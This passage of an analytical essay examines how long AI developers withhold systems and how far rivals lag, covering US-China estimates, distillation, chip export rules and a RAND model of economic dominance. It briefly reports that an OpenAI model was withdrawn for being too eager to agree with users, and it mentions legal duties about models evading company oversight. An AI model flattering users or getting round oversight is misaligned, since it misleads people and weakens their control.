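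Publication also gave away much of the advantage. Once a proof is public, any mathematician can use it without access to the AI that found it. Rivals also learn that a system can do such work, which helps them decide where to direct their own research, though not how to build the system. Others responded quickly to the cryptography papers. A panel of cryptographers assessed the new attack in November and found that it did not break the American standards, and on 3 December the US standards agency said it remained confident in them.

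The published cases are a poor sample of what unreleased systems can do, because they include only results that developers were willing to share. A company that wanted to use a discovery against others would have kept it secret, so the lack of reports of more dangerous discoveries is weak evidence that no developer is withholding one.

### What makes the wait longer

Safety testing was the main reason companies gave for delays in 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after deciding that the model's hacking ability might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

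OpenAI had also been cautious with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model fell short of the critical level. It had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI said it would release the model in phases because tests could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available*, by contrast, describes the limited preview as imposed because of the US government's safety concerns.

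Governments can also cut off access to a model after its release. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, following an American export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. During the interruption, its customers had to go back to older systems, but nothing in the description of the directive suggests that Anthropic had to stop its own research.

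Testing and legal limits hold back a system that already exists, whereas a developer short of computing power may have nothing better in-house while it waits. The clearest example is Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which like other Chinese developers has rented advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

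If the gap would double to a year, it must now be about six months. In the earlier model, a follower that can use only its released systems trails by *L* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁)/2 months of progress on average. Raising the follower's interval *T*₂ from six months to twelve adds three months to that lag. A follower with too few chips cannot avoid this by using a better private system. But the report gives a company's expectation under a complete loss of access, and a company facing new restrictions has reason to describe them as very harmful.

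Secrecy is the hardest cause of delay to document. A developer that hides a system to protect its lead will usually not say so, and may give safety as its reason. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is true, because until release a model held back for safety testing looks the same as one hidden from competitors.

### What makes the wait shorter

The incentive to sell before a rival earlier limited how long an interval could last, and it now involves very large sums. Kokotajlo (2026) notes in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's coding product reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that the company's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Revenue growing at that rate rises by about a fifth every month, so a company that delays its best product for a quarter may miss a large part of the year's new customers.

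Rivals also time their releases close together. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra two days later, saying it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. In November, OpenAI released a competing model eight days after Fable 5.2, at the same price of $8 per million units of input text and $40 per million of output. Both times, the largest gap between the two companies' products could have lasted only days.

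Falling behind on releases can hurt a company's reputation even when its research is going well. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals, although OpenAI's release intervals were a quarter as long as in 2023.

Developers also learn from users what their own tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after announcing it, because the model had become too eager to agree with people. In June it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week, when automatic monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI said in later notes that user feedback had led to changes in the tone and relevance of GPT-5.3's answers. A developer that waits a year between releases goes without this information in the meantime, and then has to correct everything at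 once in a much stronger system.

Feedback of this kind is less useful to a company that mainly wants AI for its own research, since its staff can supply it.

### What developers must disclose about internal use

Anthropic says it has a framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Only the California law deals directly with models that a company uses but has not released.

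As enacted in 2025, the Californian law applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

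The public learns much less, because a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to others, and the law exempts the summaries about internal use from public records requests. Three months between summaries is also a long time at the pace of AI development in 2026. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a model could go from first use to announcement between two summaries.

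Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that a company places on the European market. Under the Act's recitals, a model does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an AI working only on the developer's own research meets these conditions, at least until the research leads to something the developer sells.

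Companies' own policies can fill part of the gap. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of any model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, but only once it releases the model. None of these rules limits how long a developer may use a system before telling the public, and none requires it to tell a rival government anything.

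## How far behind rivals are, and whether the gap closes

Developers rarely tell outsiders how good their unreleased systems are, so researchers estimate the lag between rivals by comparing released systems. For 2025 and 2026, the estimates range from days between some American companies to about eight months between the United States and China.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table shows how long each company took to catch up with a rival's new best model, calculated from the published scores. A company counts as caught up once it has a model within one point of the rival's, the margin Epoch AI uses when it compares countries.

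| New best score | Release date | Next company to draw level | Last of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI (150) | 7 August 2025 | Google, after 103 days | Anthropic, after 109 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google (153) | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, after 23 days | Anthropic, after 79 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI (156) | 5 February 2026 | Anthropic, the same day | Google, after 14 days |

OpenAI retook the lead in late April with GPT-5.5, which scored 158. When the data ended five weeks later, neither rival had come within a point of that score.

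These figures are rough because the plausible range for a single AI model is wide, such as 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the three-month lag used in the earlier model looks long for these three companies, since only GPT-5 stayed ahead of both rivals for that long.

### The United States and China

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In Epoch AI's data, which end in December 2025, the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by taking the best Chinese score and counting back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and was never shorter than four months.

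The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by half a year. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek picked its own tests, whereas CAISI chose its set beforehand and included some that were not public. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private programming test, the scores were 44% and 78%.

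CAISI's method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance that a model solves a task is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)).

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models and converted the abilities to an Elo-style scale, on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. An eight-month lag therefore meant a large difference in ability, at least on tests.

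The debate over the gap intensified on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead had reassured American officials, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in one widely followed ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

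More detailed assessments were less dramatic. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the gap at three to five months, down from an earlier six to nine. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated at least four months and most likely six, partly because the model probably does better on tests than in practical use. Joint testing by the British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The lag in a field that matters for conflict can therefore be longer than the average lag across all tasks.

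In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched an American closed model within 93 days. Moonshot's model still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index, so the 93 days don't measure how far it was behind the leaders.

Some comparisons give the gap in performance, not time. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index for a performance gap of 2.7%. How long it takes to close such a gap depends on how fast scores are rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents went from about 12% to 66% on a test of ordinary computer tasks. If that took a year, a gain of 2.7 percentage points took less than three weeks on average. On a test where scores rose by five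 points a year, the same gain would take more than six months.

### Closed and open-weight models

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run them on their own computers. The best American models are closed. The lag of open models behind closed ones therefore overlaps heavily with China's lag behind the United States.

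Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones on average from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Its previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

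The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Release intervals explain part of the discrepancy between four months and eight. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The best closed score was 150 from August 2025 until 18 November, when it rose to 153. The closed companies' private systems must have passed 151.6 between those two releases, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind if they passed it just before the November release, and could have been more than eight months behind if they passed it soon after the August one.

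The main estimates are:

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | China and the United States | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and American models | July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
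| thezvi | Kimi K3 and closed models | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also estimated that Chinese open-weight models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### The lag between private systems

All of these estimates compare released systems, and can miss a lead that a company keeps to itself. If the leader waits longer than the follower before releasing a system, the private lag is longer than the public one:

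private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at less than two months, excluding Claude Mythos. A commenter replied that the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released its own model within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

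In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 still ranked below Anthropic's Fable on a leading index, according to Interconnects. Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model in the same class as Fable, 142 days before Kimi K3 came out. If that early version was already better than Kimi K3, and Moonshot had no stronger unreleased model, then Moonshot's internal models were at least four and a half months behind Anthropic's.

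Moonshot or another Chinese company may well have had a stronger model that it had not released. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, points out that China also has models the public cannot use, and concludes that the real gap could be smaller or larger than it appears.

### Fewer months, but more progress in each

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months later, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The middle of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5. But if AI was improving about 45% faster by the later date, 5.5 months brought as much progress as 8 months had before, and the gap in capability had not shrunk. thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser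 now." A 45% speedup seems plausible given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

The index scores fit this explanation. At the end of December 2025, the best American model scored 154.2 and the best Chinese one 146.5, a gap of 7.7 points. In late April 2026, the scores were 159.4 and 151.6, and the gap was almost exactly the same. Kimi K3 did not obviously break the pattern, since *On Kimi K3* reports an unofficial early estimate of its score that was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

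Chinese developers were therefore keeping pace but not catching up. Two dates are weak evidence, especially when the scores are this uncertain. Even if the gap on the index is constant, the difference in what the systems can do in the world could be growing.

### How results reach a rival

Followers can often reach a known level of ability with less computing power than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scored 148, with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models were released less than six months apart. A follower can save work in several ways, and release schedules affect some of them much more than others.

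Publication is the oldest way for rivals to learn a leader's methods. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its first GPT on it a year later and went on to lead the field. Published results reach everyone at once, but leading companies now keep many of their best methods private. The flow of knowledge from American to Chinese developers has partly reversed, because Americans can download and study Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese developers have to study closed American models without access to their weights.

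One way to do that is distillation, in which the follower sends a rival's stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so each account might have looked like an ordinary heavy user's.

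Distillation probably explains only some of China's progress. *On Kimi K3* argues that Moonshot clearly learned from Claude, and likely from Fable in particular, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". Moonshot would have had little time to learn from Fable 5, which came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, and customers lost access to it for part of that period. Kimi K3 was also unusually large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and size alone could account for much of the improvement.

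Distillation may also leave gaps in the copying model's skills, which The Decoder suggests could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's safeguards would fit that explanation, because they usually pass suspicious questions about hacking to an older model. A company that copied Fable's answers would then get the newest model's programming skills but an older model's hacking skills.

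This matters for the argument about release intervals, because nobody can distil a system they cannot use. Suppose a follower depends entirely on copying, and needs *c* months to copy a system after its release. If the leader holds each system back for *h* months and releases one every *T* months, the follower's newest system trails the leader's private one by

*h* + *c* months when the follower finishes copying, and *h* + *c* + *T* months just before it finishes the next copy.

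With a delay of 3.5 months, 2.5 months between releases and two months to copy a system by distillation, the lag would vary between 5.5 and 8 months. A rival laboratory that does its own research can keep improving between the leader's releases, but one that depends on copying has to wait for them. Holding systems back can therefore lengthen a rival's lag to the extent that it relies on copying.

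Employees who move to a rival bring knowledge that can't be learned from their old company's products. In 2025 Meta hired a new AI research team, including many people from OpenAI and other rivals. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released that April, had scored about 11 points below the best model then available. A year later, the new team's Muse Spark scored less than three points below the best and matched a model Anthropic had released two months earlier. Meta also spent enormous amounts on computing power, so its recovery cannot be credited to the new staff alone.

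Theft can give rivals information that no one would publish. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files might save a rival years of trial and error in building its own data centres, and stolen model weights would save far more.

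Rivals can also find the same method independently, especially once they know it works. OpenAI showed with o1-preview in September 2024 that a model could become much better at hard problems by reasoning at length before it answered, but hid most of that reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. Interconnects notes that DeepSeek did this faster than many American companies. The announcement alone probably helped by showing other laboratories where to look. A leader that said nothing would have withheld that hint too.

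### The American rule on remote access to chips

A rival that knows how to catch up still needs enough computing power to do so. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese laboratories could rent American-designed chips abroad without importing them.

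The rule may widen the gap. If the follower makes progress at a fraction *q* of the leader's pace, its lag grows by 1 − *q* months every month. A follower that starts six months behind will be 8.4 months behind after a year at 80% of the leader's pace, or 12 months behind after a year at half the leader's pace. The rule would also take away rented chips, which seem to have helped Kimi K3. *On Kimi K3* argues that it should be a while before Moonshot can gain as much again from a bigger model, and losing rented chips would make that wait longer.

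Nearly all estimates of the lag predate the rule, so they do not show its effect. That effect depends on how many licences the US government grants, how well it enforces the rule, and how quickly Chinese companies can turn to domestic chips. A company with fewer chips could still use distillation and published research. Because Chinese models are open-weight, foreign customers can run them on their own hardware even if the developers cannot serve them.

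### RAND's model of a lead that pays for itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma asks when a temporary lead in AGI would become a permanent economic one. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- technology, or how much better the leader's AI is
- deployment, or how much more widely its economy uses AI
- hardware, or how much more capacity it has for running AI

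Each gap can widen the others. Better AI is worth using in more places, and wider use provides experience that helps improve it. Both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows wider use.

The most important part of the model is the equation for technology. Once the leader's head start is over,

yearly change in the technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap.

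The model measures gaps as logarithms of ratios, so a leader whose AI is twice as good as the follower's has a gap of 0.69. The technology gap shrinks if λ is negative, because the follower learns what the leader knows, and grows if λ is positive, because the leader's better AI helps it improve faster. β measures how much the leader learns from deployment.

Small changes in λ greatly affect the gap. The table shows what happens to a leader whose AI starts out twice as good as the follower's, if only λ affects the gap.

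| Value of λ | Leader's advantage after five years |
|---|---|
| −0.30, the fastest fading that Sytsma considers | 1.2 times |
| −0.14 | 1.4 times |
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.10 | 3.1 times |
| 0.50, the strongest feedback that Sytsma considers | About 4,600 times |

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates for fully automated AI research. Sytsma took a fourfold speedup in software progress, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speedup remains after copying by the follower. This gives about 0.5 a year.

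The calculation estimates how much faster the leader's AI improves than the follower's, which would add a fixed amount to the gap each year. But the model uses this figure as λ, which multiplies the existing gap. The two approaches give the same result only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the model makes it grow faster than the estimate implies.

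### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. During the head start, the leader pulls ahead in all three areas for reasons outside the model, and this outside help then fades. With a middling value, a three-month head start makes the leader's technology about 13% better than the follower's. A head start in this sense therefore differs from a lag, though either could realistically last a few months.

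In half the runs, capital flows at once to wherever AI has raised productivity. In the rest, it builds up slowly from savings. The table shows the results after 20 years.

| Head start | Gap closes over time (fast capital) | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold (fast capital) | Leader at least 100 times richer (fast capital) | Leader at least 100 times richer (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
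| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start hardly affects whether the gap closes, and it only modestly affects how wide the gap becomes within 20 years. With fast capital, a head start eight times as long makes the extreme outcome only about a third more common.

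The value of λ matters much more. It was positive in 96% of the runs where the leader became 100 times richer. In almost all of the other 4%, the leader pulled away by spending its extra income on hardware. Sytsma explains in a shorter account of the work that this can happen even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because the follower still cannot afford the same infrastructure. Learning from deployment was the main cause in only two runs out of 2,024, since leaders that began this way usually ran short of hardware.

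These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so none of them is the probability that an outcome will happen. Sytsma drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62.5% of runs. In this model a positive λ always widens the gap in the end, so at most about 37.5% of runs could close it. If λ had ranged from −0.50 to 0.30, that limit would have been about 62.5%.

The ranges for the other feedbacks also favour the leader. While hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if the feedback between technology and deployment is stronger than the forces that make both gaps fade. In Sytsma's ranges, this feedback averages 0.25 and the opposing forces never exceed 0.11. Sytsma says there is no historical evidence for the size of these feedbacks, and used wide ranges for that reason.

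The extreme outcome, in which the leader becomes 100 times richer, is also slow to arrive. It takes about ten years on average even when technology feeds its own growth, and longer when it does not. When the gap widens without reaching 100-fold, the leader is only about 30% richer on average after 20 years, so many of these cases hardly count as dominance. The equations are linear, so catching up does not get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, some of the gaps that widen endlessly would instead become very large but limited.

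The gap between American and Chinese scores provides a rough test of the model. It stayed steady from December 2025 to April 2026, which suggests that the forces widening it and the forces narrowing it nearly cancelled out. That would put λ, their combined effect, close to zero, near the middle of its range. But the argument for a positive λ is about what happens when AI does all of its own research, and it was far from doing that in those months.

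Sytsma also tested whether a follower could fight back by restricting the leader's access to hardware and slowing its research once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength effort prevented the extreme outcome in 68% of cases when the technology gap was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6% when it was. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully.

### What a leader loses by not deploying

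In RAND's model, a leader learns and makes money by deploying its systems. This counts against the idea that a leader gains by holding them back.

Suppose the leader's AI is twice as good, but the leader is so cautious that the follower's economy uses AI twice as widely. Assume also that β has its middle value of 0.5 and that the deployment gap stays constant. If λ is 0.1, the follower learns so much from use that it erases the leader's technological lead in a little over two years. If λ is 0.5, the leader's faster research exactly offsets the follower's experience, so the lead stays the same. The leader would still earn less from its AI than it could, which would leave it less to spend on hardware.

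The follower could quickly win customers who cannot buy the leader's best system, since they may choose a slightly weaker one that is cheap and available. The follower would then gain revenue and experience. Axios reports that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

But the model leaves out a drawback of deployment, which is that rivals can copy systems they can use. It also counts deployment across the whole economy, so it cannot represent a company that uses its newest system only for its own research. That company would lose little by not selling the system if research were the most valuable use of its computers, as could happen when progress is very steep. It could also sell its previous system while keeping the newest one to itself, which is roughly what the leading developers already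 do for a few months at a time. Developers usually have to decide how long to wait before releasing a system. With each extra month, they give up some revenue and feedback but keep others from copying it.

### Dominance through growth alone

Sytsma cites Davidson's argument (2025) that a country whose economy grew faster than everyone else's could become dominant in practice through economic size alone. Such a country might not need to hold anything back or attack anyone.

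Suppose a leading country produces a quarter of the world's output and everyone else grows by 3% a year. The time it would need to reach larger shares is:

| Leader's yearly growth | Half of world output | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 50 years | 87 years |
| 30% | 5 years | 14 years | 24 years |
| 100% | 1.7 years | 5 years | 9 years |

A country with 99% of world output could outspend all its rivals combined by 99 to 1. But the table assumes nobody else's growth speeds up for years, and the measured lags suggest a rival would have similar AI within months. If the follower starts growing at the leader's new rate eight months later, the leader's output rises relative to the follower's by only 17% at 30% growth, or 56% at 100% growth, and then the ratio stops changing. A larger advantage would require growth that keeps accelerating, or something that stops the follower from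 using the AI it has, such as a shortage of chips.

A larger economy would also have to give the leader control over rivals. Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey, and leaves that question to politics and deterrence. Nuclear weapons can protect a country with a far smaller economy, as they do Russia.
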